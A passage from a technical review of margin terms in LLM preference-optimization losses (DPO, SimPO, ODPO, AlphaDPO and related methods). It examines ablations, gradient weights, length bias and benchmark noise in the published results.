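γ-PO has the highest average throughout, but its lead over SimPO is 2.1 points on the original data and 1.4 and 1.6 points on the noisier sets. If it worked mainly by suppressing wrong labels, the lead should grow as wrong labels become more common. The advantage of label smoothing does grow, from 0.2 points to 1.0. These differences are small compared with the benchmark's standard error of about 1.4 points, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits a general benefit from reweighting better than a specific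 defence against noise.

AlphaDPO also raises the margin on pairs with wide gaps, but it measures the gap against the reference. Wu, Wang and colleagues use SimPO's score with the margin

m = γ + αM*,

where M* is DPO's implicit reward gap, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. The pairs on which the policy has moved furthest from the reference in the winner's favour get the largest margins. Since M* averages zero, α changes how the margins are distributed without changing their average. The method treats the margin as a fixed number at each update, so γ-PO's equivalence to a set of positive weights holds here too.

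The paper derives γ by interpreting SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference policy. That interpretation doesn't produce a margin, because a uniform policy gives every response the same average log-probability per token, which makes the reference gap zero. The paper's explanation is that a reward model picked the winner and the loser, but how they were picked has no effect on a uniform distribution.

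The ablations are more useful. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2. A stronger reward model labelled the Llama data here than in the paper's other Llama experiment.

| Margin | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| γ only (SimPO) | 55.6% | 30.2% |
| αM* only | 51.2% | 31.9% |
| γ + αM* (AlphaDPO) | 58.7% | 32.3% |

The varying part of the margin adds 3.1 points on Llama and 2.1 on Mistral. The constant part adds 7.5 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Mistral, so its effect depends heavily on the model and its data.

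Wu, Wang and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the reference on the winning and losing responses. As α increased, the LC win rate rose while the divergence stayed level with SimPO's or fell slightly, which is what one would hope for if the margins distributed training effort better across the pairs. Assigning the same margins to pairs at random would test whether the policy's own gaps are a good basis for distributing that effort.

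## The case that margins carry information about preference strength

A preference label records which response won but not by how much. In DPO, a safe answer that beats a dangerous one gets the same label as a summary that beats a slightly clumsier one. Developers who know the size of the difference can put it in the margin, and many papers credit the gains from margins to this extra information. The experiments suggest the information helps, but much of the benefit seems to come from weighting some pairs more than others, which doesn't require a margin. A constant margin can also produce part of the benefit.

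How much strength labels add depends on how the pairs were labeled. With enough noisy human judgments of similar pairs, a model can learn the size of a gap from how often each side wins, so strength labels mainly reduce the amount of data needed. When a scoring model labels the pairs, the higher-scoring response wins every time, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1.5, so the win rate doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

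### What the Gumbel derivation supports

Amini and colleagues justify ODPO's offset Δ by modelling rewards with Gumbel noise. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, here centred on d, so the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by more than Δ is σ(d − Δ).

The derivation is correct, but a known score difference supports a more specific claim than "more than Δ". If the noisy lead is exactly Δ, the likelihood is the logistic density, σ(d − Δ) · σ(Δ − d), which is highest at d = Δ. If an annotator calls the winner "slightly better", meaning a lead between 0 and t, the likelihood is σ(d) − σ(d − t), which is highest at d = t/2. Only the strongest category, which has no upper limit, leads to the margin loss. ODPO treats every pair this way, so its loss keeps falling as d grows, even when the preference is weak. *Beyond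 Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a framework for training reward models on ordinal labels like these, with techniques that carry over to DPO.

### When ODPO's offset is negative

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues use

m = α log(score of winner − score of loser), with α = 1.

The logarithm is negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1. Substituting m into the DPO loss gives

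log(1 + Δs · e^(−d)),

where Δs is the score difference. For wide gaps, this is almost the same as multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by Δs. The table compares the gradient weights at the start of training, when d = 0.

| Score difference | Offset | Weight with the offset | Weight if the difference multiplies the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
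| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

ODPO's log offset is therefore close to a weighting scheme that gives clear preferences more influence and pairs with almost equal scores very little.

The sign of the offset depends on the scoring scale. In the sentiment experiment, a classifier scores negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive reviews between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. Two reviews with opposite sentiments differ by 1 to 2, so their offset is between 0 and 0.69. The toxicity scores are classifier probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1, so essentially every pair gets a negative offset. The summarization experiment uses human ratings from 1 to 7, and any two unequal ratings differ by at least 1. A one-point difference leaves DPO unchanged, and larger differences give positive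 offsets of up to 1.79.

All three experiments train on fixed datasets, so ODPO is another offline method that often shifts the loss to the left. Amini and colleagues note that their loss matches the older softmax-margin loss only when the offset can't be negative, a condition that two of their three experiments don't meet.

### ODPO's experiments

In the sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews. They sampled two continuations per prompt and used the classifier to pick the winner. They then trained models with DPO and ODPO, using 14 values of β, and sampled from each model twice. A result is on the Pareto front if no other result has both a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. ODPO produced all the points on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500.

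A separate comparison with β = 0.5 shows the size of the difference more clearly. Each cell shows the reward (the average probability of positive sentiment), followed by the KL divergence.

| Training pairs | SLiC-HF, margin 1 | DPO | ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71, KL 0.55 | 0.72, KL 0.39 | 0.76, KL 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.81, KL 3.6 | 0.83, KL 4.1 | 0.87, KL 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.85, KL 209 | 0.86, KL 32 | 0.89, KL 19 |

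ODPO achieves a higher reward while moving less from the reference model at every dataset size. SLiC-HF, which uses a constant margin, does worse than ODPO, but its hinge loss and lack of a reference term could also explain this. A version of ODPO with the same offset on every pair would have been a cleaner control.

For toxicity, they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B on responses to prompts likely to produce toxic text. ODPO produced all the points on the front with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. In the two smaller settings, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it by almost half. A left shift weakens the push on every pair, so larger required gaps can't explain ODPO's advantage. A more likely reason is that pairs with nearly equal toxicity had less influence on its training.

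The evidence from summarization is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B with ODPO and with DPO on human ratings of summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries on 100 test posts. ODPO's win rates at five sampling temperatures were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

The paper's ablations help separate the effect of the information in the offset from the effect of shifting the loss to the right. With 5,000 sentiment pairs, the log-scaled offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the raw score difference needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Both offsets contain the same information because they are computed from the same scores. But if x is the score difference, x − log x is at least 1, so the raw offset shifts the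 loss at least 1 further to the right on every pair. The extra KL divergence is what a larger right shift would produce. Both versions beat DPO.

Amini and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 1 with 7,500 pairs, and larger values tended to raise both reward and KL divergence. Larger margins usually have this effect, but increasing α also makes the negative offsets more negative. Raising α from 0 to 1 changes the offset from 0 to −2.3 for a pair with a score difference of 0.1, but only to 0.41 for a pair with a difference of 1.5. The policy probably moved further because the opposite-sentiment pairs, which all favour positive reviews, came to dominate training.

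### Strength margins in reward models

Reward models used margins based on preference strength before DPO did. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators whether the winner was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that included "unsure"). The reward model's loss subtracted a margin that depended on the answer. The small version of the margin used values of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large version used 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on the test set.

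| Annotators' rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The largest gain is on the clearest pairs, which Meta considered the most important for improving the chat model. The overall gain is only about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 batches of annotations, so the standard error of a single accuracy measurement is at least 0.4 points. Meta also didn't test a constant margin, so even this small gain may not depend on the ratings.

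As a side effect, the margins pushed the reward scores into a high and a low cluster, and larger margins did so more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning might be sensitive to this change. Doubling every reward difference has the same effect on the KL-regularized objective as halving β, so a margin in the reward model can make the final policy less conservative even if the ranking of responses stays the same.

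Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling, and using preference strength has not become standard practice. One would expect diminishing returns if a large set of binary labels already reveals most of the preference strength. The ratings may also have become less informative. As Llama 2-Chat improved, annotators marked a sharply rising share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure", and those pairs have a margin of zero.

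Other developers used scores instead of verbal ratings. *UltraFeedback* (2023) set the margin to the difference between the two responses' scores, rescaled to at most 1. For datasets that contain only rankings, it set the margin to zero. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) measured preference strength and used it as the margin. Using the margin by itself on strong preferences helped only a little, because those pairs already had large differences, but adding it to all the data improved the reward model more.

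### Margins compared with weights

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested whether a margin is a good way to use strength labels. Three to five annotators judged each pair as slightly better, better or much better, which the researchers coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, they had 6,766 training pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model with the ordinary loss, with m as a margin, and with a new "scaled" loss that multiplies the ordinary loss by m:

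−m log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w and r_l are the reward model's scores for the winner and loser. The margin and scaled losses use identical labels, so a difference between them can't come from the amount of information. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

| Loss | Trained from the chat model | Trained from a rating-prediction model |
|---|---|---|
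| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When training started from the chat model, adding a margin did not raise the score, while scaling the loss raised it by 1.2 points. The rating-prediction model, which was trained with a squared error to predict each response's helpfulness score, scored 93.0 without any preference training. The scaled loss and the rating-prediction model both use preference strength without a margin, and both did better than the ordinary loss. The differences are small for a benchmark of this size, but they fit the view that strength information is useful and that a margin is a poor way to add it.

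The gradient weights may explain why. When training starts at d = 0, margins of 1 and 3 give weights of 0.73 and 0.95, so a "much better" pair counts only 1.3 times as much as a "slightly better" one. In the scaled loss, it counts three times as much. The margin loss ratio increases as d grows during training, reaching 4.2 at d = 3. ODPO's log offset separates the pairs from the start because it assigns large left shifts to the weakest preferences, whereas in HelpSteer2-Preference even a slight preference gets a right shift of 1.

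When Wang and colleagues used the same three losses for DPO, the differences nearly vanished. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% for ordinary DPO, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with scaling, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, the three scored between 52.6% and 52.9%, all below the starting model's 55.7%. Wang and colleagues say scaled DPO performed best and credit preference strength, but these results don't support a ranking. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) nevertheless kept the scaled loss for its reward models.

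### Should strong or weak preferences count more?

ODPO and the scaled loss put more weight on strong preferences. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, does the reverse. The method, MADPO, trains a reward model first and then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight that depends on the reward model's gap h. The weight is

w = σ(c·h)/σ(h),

where c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting implicit gap on a small-gap pair is c·h, so the policy learns an exaggerated version of a subtle preference. MADPO's name suggests a margin in the loss, but the weight sits outside the sigmoid and doesn't shift it.

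Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. MADPO beat DPO more often than it lost, by 31 to 35 percentage points depending on the sampling temperature. Against the untrained model, DPO led by 42 to 45 points. With only the reduced weight on strong preferences, the lead was 48 to 52 points, and with only the amplified weight on weak preferences, it was 80 to 83.

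The amplification may work mainly by correcting labels. With c = 4, a pair's weight is 1.34 if the reward model agrees with the label by a gap of 1, and 0.07 if it disagrees by the same amount (h = −1). Agreement can raise a pair's weight by at most about 42%, while disagreement can remove nearly all of it, though Rho resets the weight to 1 for very large disagreements to keep training stable. So MADPO mostly ignores labels that the reward model mildly disagrees with. A simpler control would drop those pairs and run ordinary DPO on the rest. Rho didn't compare MADPO with ODPO or a constant margin, and cautions that the results cover one model family and one task.

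Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a way to reconcile the two approaches. They score each pair by the size of the reward model's gap minus the size of the policy's own implicit gap. Pairs score highest when the reward model clearly prefers one response and the policy hasn't yet learned to separate the two. On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the top 40% by this score worked better than selecting by either gap alone. This method uses preference strength to choose the training pairs, without making the loss depend on it.

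### Inferring strength by comparing preferences

Numerical ratings are hard to keep consistent, since two annotators can agree on the winner and still give different scores. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use a simpler judgment of which of two preference pairs has the stronger preference. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the policy's current implicit gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one. It limits the margin to between 0 and 10, so every shift is to the right or zero. Only the stronger pair receives a gradient.

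DPO-PoP has two versions. DPO-PoP-random pairs preferences at random. A preference stronger than 90% of the others receives a gradient in about 90% of its pairings, and one stronger than 10% does in about 10%, so this version combines a margin with heavier weighting of strong preferences. DPO-PoP-iter trains on every preference equally often by matching each with weaker ones.

Chittepu and colleagues first built the strength comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with each method and compared its responses with plain DPO's using UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. They then repeated the comparison with an independent reward model, using one training run per method. The score-based margin is the raw score difference. The last column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

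| Method | Wins against DPO, UltraRM | Wins against DPO, independent judge | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 59.4% | 11.7% |
| Score-based margin | 61.3% | 62.8% | 12.4% |
| Scaled loss | 53.7% | 57.6% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP-iter | 57.8% | 59.3% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP-random | 62.4% | 64.3% | 14.2% |

The constant margin is the most useful control because it contains no information about strength. Measured from an even split, its advantage is 43% of the score-based margin's with UltraRM as the judge and 74% with the independent judge. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the right shift itself, although the constant margin did not improve the AlpacaEval 2 score. The constant was set to 1, which may be too low, and the average score difference would have been a fairer choice. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin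 on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also reports benefits from a margin without strength ratings. Chittepu and colleagues describe this margin as the average reward gap in each training batch, so all pairs in a batch share the same value.

The scaled loss ranks last among the trained alternatives, although it succeeded in reward models. But the ranking depends on training length. After two passes through the data instead of one, the scaled loss's win rate rose to 59.5% and the constant margin's to 57.6%, while the score-based margin's fell to 56.1%. DPO-PoP, which used the same number of updates as the two-pass runs, still had a higher win rate of 62.4%.

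In another experiment, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of randomly paired preferences from a set of 5,000. DPO-PoP-random won 62.2% of comparisons with DPO, the score-based margin won 56.9%, and the constant margin won 53.1%. Here DPO-PoP also used new judgments from a strong model, which the other methods did not.

Chittepu and colleagues report DPO-PoP's largest gain, 17 percentage points over the score-based margin, when training on only 7,500 preferences. But DPO-PoP had at least four times as many training examples as the other methods, because it paired the same preferences repeatedly. With equal numbers of examples, DPO-PoP-random won 57% of comparisons, the constant margin 56% and the score-based margin 60%. The gain in this setting may therefore come from longer training.

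Chittepu and colleagues also tested both versions of DPO-PoP with corrupted labels. They flipped each strength comparison with a probability of one half, which removes all the strength information, and the win rates of both versions fell. (The "random" in DPO-PoP-random refers to how the method pairs preferences, not to this corruption.) This is the best evidence that correct strength labels help, but it doesn't show that they help through the margin, because flipping a comparison also changes which pair receives the gradient. DPO-PoP-iter had the highest accuracy of any method on held-out preference pairs, at 80%. Its accuracy rose slightly when the strength comparisons were flipped, so that result doesn't depend on strength information.

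The second test made errors more likely when two preferences were similar in strength, and a higher temperature added more noise. If the strengths are in UltraFeedback's score points, the test ranks two preferences that differ by 2 points correctly 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 53% of the time at 16. DPO-PoP-random won 56% of comparisons at a temperature of 1 and 59% at 16. Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to annotator noise. With labels that close to random, it could equally mean that the right shift and the extra updates produce much of the gain without any information about strength.

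## The case that length explains the gains, and what ablations show

SimPO's constant margin contains no information about preference strength, yet SimPO beats DPO on chat benchmarks. Response length is another possible explanation. Judges, particularly language models, often favour longer responses. RainbowPO (Zhao et al.) cites one set of comparisons in which models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their responses. A loss that changes how much a model writes can therefore change its score without making the responses better. SimPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length, so this division may explain some of the gain attributed to the margin.

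### How length enters the loss

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses usually have lower totals. If a policy gives each token an average log-probability of −1, a 300-token response scores −300 and a 200-token response scores −200. If the loss compares these sums without a reference policy, with β = 0.1, the gap d is −10 when the longer response is preferred and +10 when the shorter one is. The gradient weight is almost 1 in the first case and about 0.00005 in the second, so training consists almost entirely of making preferred responses more probable when they are the longer ones.

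DPO avoids this problem by subtracting the reference policy's log-probability, so d starts at zero on every pair. But length can still produce a gap during training. If the policy raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1, the 300-token winner gains 30 nats and the 200-token loser gains 20. With β = 0.1, d rises to 1, even though the per-token increase is the same in both responses. Meng and colleagues also point out that a longer response contributes more tokens to DPO's gradient, so it can dominate the update.

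Length normalization removes both effects. In the example, each response's average rises by 0.1 and the gap stays at zero. Each response also has the same total weight in the gradient, however many tokens it has.

Park and colleagues' R-DPO keeps the summed score and corrects for length with the margin m = α(|y_l| − |y_w|). Suppose 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, only because A is 100 tokens longer. Plain DPO fits a gap of 0.85 in A's favour. R-DPO lowers the fitted gap by 100α, so α = 0.0085 brings it to zero. With α = 0.05, the smallest value that Meng and colleagues tried, the gap would be −4.15, a strong preference for the shorter response. When each pair has a single label, the margin mostly changes how much weight each pair gets. At the start of training with α = 0.05, a pair has a weight of 0.08 if the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser and 0.92 if it is 50 tokens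 shorter.

The margin's sign is easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues write the length-penalized reward as r − α|y|, which correctly describes what the policy should maximize, but substituting it for the implicit reward in DPO's loss would reverse the margin and push the policy towards longer responses.

Meng and colleagues compared R-DPO with DPO on four starting models. On AlpacaEval 2, R-DPO's responses were between 1% and 10% shorter. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate was 2.3 points higher on one model and within a point of DPO's on the other three. The length margin therefore shortened responses, as intended, but did little to raise the LC win rate.

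### The size of SimPO's margin

The same margin value can require very different leads in SimPO and DPO. SimPO's γ applies to the average log-probability per token, so with β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred response has to lead by 0.5 nats per token. That is 100 nats over the whole response if both responses have 200 tokens, and 200 nats if both have 400. In DPO with β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a lead of 10 nats at any length.

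The table converts Meng and colleagues' tuned values. For the "base" rows, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on dialogues and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. For the "instruct" rows, they started from a released chat model and built the pairs from its own responses.

| Starting model | β | γ | Required lead per token (nats) | Over two 200-token responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
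| Mistral-7B, base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 160 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 112 |

The required lead per token varies almost sevenfold, and both Mistral values of γ lie outside the paper's recommended range of 0.5 to 1.5.

### SimPO's ablations

In 2024, Meng and colleagues tested versions of SimPO without the margin and without length normalization on the two Mistral models. They later added each component to DPO. These runs cover six combinations, shown here with their LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

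| Score | Reference policy | Margin | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per token (SimPO) | No | Yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| Average per token | No | No | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| Sum over tokens | No | Yes | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| Sum over tokens (DPO) | Yes | No | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| Sum over tokens | Yes | Yes | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| Average per token | Yes | No | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Removing length normalization lowers SimPO's win rate by 9.6 points on the base model and 13.0 on the instruct model, while removing the margin lowers it by only 4.7 and 1.2. The paper reports a standard error for SimPO's win rate of 1.2 points on the base model and 1.4 on the instruct model, so the margin's effect on the instruct model could be noise. The margin removed from the instruct model is also much smaller, at 0.12 nats per token compared with 0.80 for the base model.

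The results without length normalization may exaggerate its importance. Methods that use sums need a much smaller β than methods that use averages, and Meng and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. They don't report which β they used for the version without normalization. If they kept it at 2 or 2.5 when they switched from averages to sums, typical gaps would have become hundreds of times larger, and most pairs would have had a gradient weight close to 0 or 1.

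Adding length normalization to DPO is a better test because DPO's score already worked with sums. On the base model, normalization raised the win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's, without any margin. On the instruct model, it lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since length bias is strong in the base model's pairs, while winners and losers in the instruct model's pairs have similar lengths.

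The margin's contribution on the base model also depends on the reference policy. With length normalization but neither a reference nor a margin, the win rate is 16.8%. Adding the reference raises it to 21.0%, and adding the margin instead raises it to 21.5%. The margin therefore seems to make up for the missing reference, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that γ stands in for one. The instruct model's results don't fit this view, because the length-normalized loss scores 9.2 points higher without the reference than with it, so there was no drop in performance for the margin to make up.

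Adding a margin to DPO itself did not help the base model and lowered the instruct model's win rate by 3.8 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference term already gives each pair a margin. But Yuan and colleagues found that this margin is often negative, so it's hard to see how it could replace one that is always positive. A simpler explanation is that tuning β had already set how far the policy should move, and adding a positive margin acts much like lowering β.

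Meng and colleagues also increased γ in steps on the base model. The winning response scored higher than the losing one on a growing share of held-out pairs, but the LC win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the winning responses. A policy can satisfy a large margin by making both responses less likely, as long as the losing response's likelihood falls further. Wu, Huang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate when they varied RePO's cutoff.

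### Does SimPO win by length?

To measure length bias, Meng and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under each trained model. On held-out responses, the correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The starting model's correlation was similar to SimPO's. DPO's reference term therefore protects somewhat against length bias, but less than SimPO's length normalization does.

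These correlations describe how the models score existing responses but don't predict how much the models write. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's responses were 26% longer than DPO's on the base Mistral, 21% longer on the instruct Mistral, 13% longer on the base Llama and 3% shorter on the instruct Llama. Removing length normalization from SimPO made responses 26% longer on the base Mistral but 6% shorter on the instruct Mistral, where the win rate fell most. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output of models trained without normalization, so those models' poor results reflect degraded text as well as excess length.

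The SimPO paper argues that its method exploits length very little because its length-controlled (LC) win rate is consistently higher than its unadjusted win rate. This isn't true of the instruct Mistral (32.1% LC, 34.8% unadjusted), and the comparison is weak evidence anyway. The LC win rate estimates how a model would do if its responses were as long as those of the fixed baseline model, so a model that writes less than the baseline tends to gain from the adjustment. The base Mistral had a higher LC win rate than unadjusted rate (8.4% against 6.2%) before any preference training.

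Later runs on the instruct Llama show a clearer length effect. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the winners and losers, DPO and SimPO both had an unadjusted win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's responses were 11% shorter, and its LC win rate was 53.7% against DPO's 48.2%. This 5.5-point lead comes entirely from the length adjustment. Winning as often with shorter responses is an advantage, but length normalization is a more obvious cause of it than the margin.

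### Adding a margin to a tuned DPO

The RainbowPO study separated more than ten preference losses into components and tested these one at a time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained for three passes through the data. They first found the best β for DPO and then tried several margins at that β. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates from two judges.

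| Method | GPT-4, LC | GPT-4, unadjusted | Llama-3-70B, LC | Llama-3-70B, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| DPO with margin | 41.7% | 39.9% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 44.3% | 42.4% | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Length-normalized DPO with margin | 42.8% | 41.4% | 61.0% | 59.8% |

The margin lowered six of the eight scores, but most of the changes are within the noise, since the standard error with GPT-4 as the judge is about 0.8 points for the LC win rate and 1.5 for the unadjusted rate. A margin that is too small per token can't explain the lack of improvement in plain DPO, because the margin also didn't help in the length-normalized rows, where it applies per token, as in SimPO.

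The search favours DPO without a margin, because Zhao and colleagues kept the β that worked best without one. A margin shifts the loss to the right, which moves the policy further from the reference, so the best β with a margin is probably higher. Tuning the two together might have removed the small drops in performance. But it would have to improve on DPO without a margin to show that a margin adds anything β can't.

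Length normalization raised the LC win rate with GPT-4 as the judge by 2.4 points and made responses 10% shorter, but left the unadjusted win rate almost unchanged. The LC gain comes from winning about as often with shorter responses, as with SimPO on the same starting model.

Zhao and colleagues' own method brings the margin back as part of a mixed baseline, which weights the reference policy's per-token gap by w and the margin by 1 − w. Setting w to 1 gives length-normalized DPO, and 0 gives SimPO. The best mixture had an LC win rate of 47.5%, compared with 44.3% for length-normalized DPO, but with the Llama judge, the gain was only 0.5 points. The mixture both adds the margin and reduces the weight on the reference, so it's unclear which change helped.

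The final version, RainbowPO, adds a longer warm-up and a factor that varies by prompt, and reached 51.7%. Removing length normalization lowered this score to 45.7% and made responses 12% longer. Removing the mixture lowered the score by only 1.1 points, and the version without it scored slightly higher with the Llama judge.

SimPO's lead over DPO also varies with training time. After one pass through the data, SimPO led by 10.0 points (48.0% against 38.0%). After three passes and some further tuning, it led by 4.8 points, because DPO had improved a great deal and SimPO hardly at all. The unadjusted win rates were then almost equal, at 44.6% and 43.9%, and SimPO's responses were 19% shorter. If the margin mainly speeds up training, as the calculations for pairs with one label suggest, its apparent benefit would be expected to shrink like this, but SimPO's other differences from DPO could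 produce the same pattern.

### A margin designed to control length

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) adds a length-dependent margin to SimPO's score. The method, LMPO, first adjusts each response's average log-probability for length:

p = exp(average log-probability × average length of the pair / length of the response).

It then computes

(1 − p_w) · (1 − (p_w − p_l)⁵),

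where p_w and p_l belong to the winner and loser. LMPO rescales this quantity to have a mean of zero over training, multiplies it by a constant and adds a fixed margin.

Suppose both responses have an average log-probability of −1. Before rescaling, the formula gives 0.63 if they are equally long, 0.48 if the winner has 300 tokens and the loser 100, and 0.87 if those lengths are reversed. As in R-DPO, a short winner gets a larger margin than a long one. The fifth power contributes very little, because p_w and p_l differ by only 0.38 in the unequal cases, and 0.38⁵ is about 0.008. The margin is therefore close to 1 − p_w and is largest for winners with a low length-adjusted probability under the policy.

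The table compares SimPO and LMPO on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | LC, SimPO | LC, LMPO | Unadjusted, SimPO | Unadjusted, LMPO | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 17.7% | 20.9% | 16.5% | 14.9% | −25% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 29.7% | 29.8% | 31.7% | 28.0% | −20% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 21.6% | 21.3% | 20.0% | 17.7% | −12% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 43.9% | 43.7% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0% |

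On three of the models, LMPO's responses are shorter and win less often, and on two of those the length adjustment almost exactly cancels the drop in win rate. Only the base Mistral has a higher LC win rate with LMPO. LMPO thus shows that a margin can shorten responses even after length normalization, but the results give little sign that it improves them. The shortening isn't reliable either. On Arena-Hard, which makes no adjustment for length, LMPO beat SimPO by 3.2 points on the base Llama with responses that were 27% longer.

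The LMPO researchers trained SimPO on the base Mistral themselves and obtained 17.7%, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported 21.5%. That 3.8-point difference is nearly as large as the 4.7 points that the margin added in the original ablation.

### Margins, length and learned scales

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Khorasani and colleagues, who published their study of uncertainty-normalized margins in September 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, whose annotators rate each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). Their simplest margin loss, which they call fixed-margin DPO, is

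−log σ(d − k),

where k is the strength rating. The name is a little misleading, because "fixed" refers to the rule that turns ratings into margins, and the margin itself varies between pairs.

Their full method makes two changes. It divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, while keeping the reference policy, and it divides the whole quantity inside the sigmoid by a learned scale q for each prompt:

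−log σ((d − k)/q), with q between 0.5 and 2.

The scale changes how much a prompt counts, but not the required lead. At the start of training, a pair with k = 1 has a gradient weight of 1.76 if q is 0.5 and 0.31 if q is 2, so one prompt can count almost six times as much as another.

To learn the scales, Khorasani and colleagues trained five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured the reward gaps on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. Prompts on which the pilot models fell short of the required margin tend to get a larger scale and less weight.

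GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers on AlpacaEval against stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the benchmark's usual judge. The table gives the main results.

| Method | LC win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.39% | 2,148 |
| DPO with margin 0.75k | 17.29% | 2,284 |
| DPO with margin k | 15.72% | 2,348 |
| DPO with margin k and learned scales | 16.98% | 2,323 |
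| SimPO | 15.30% | 2,152 |
| Length-normalized DPO with margin k | 17.83% | 2,374 |
| Length-normalized DPO with margin k and learned scales | 21.62% | 2,060 |

Khorasani and colleagues label the second row ODPO, but they use 0.75k as the offset instead of the logarithm in Amini and colleagues' main experiments. Their version therefore differs from fixed-margin DPO only in the size of the margin. As the multiplier on k goes from 0 to 0.75 to 1, the win rate shows no trend, going from 16.39% to 17.29% to 15.72%, but length increases to 6% and then 9% above DPO's.

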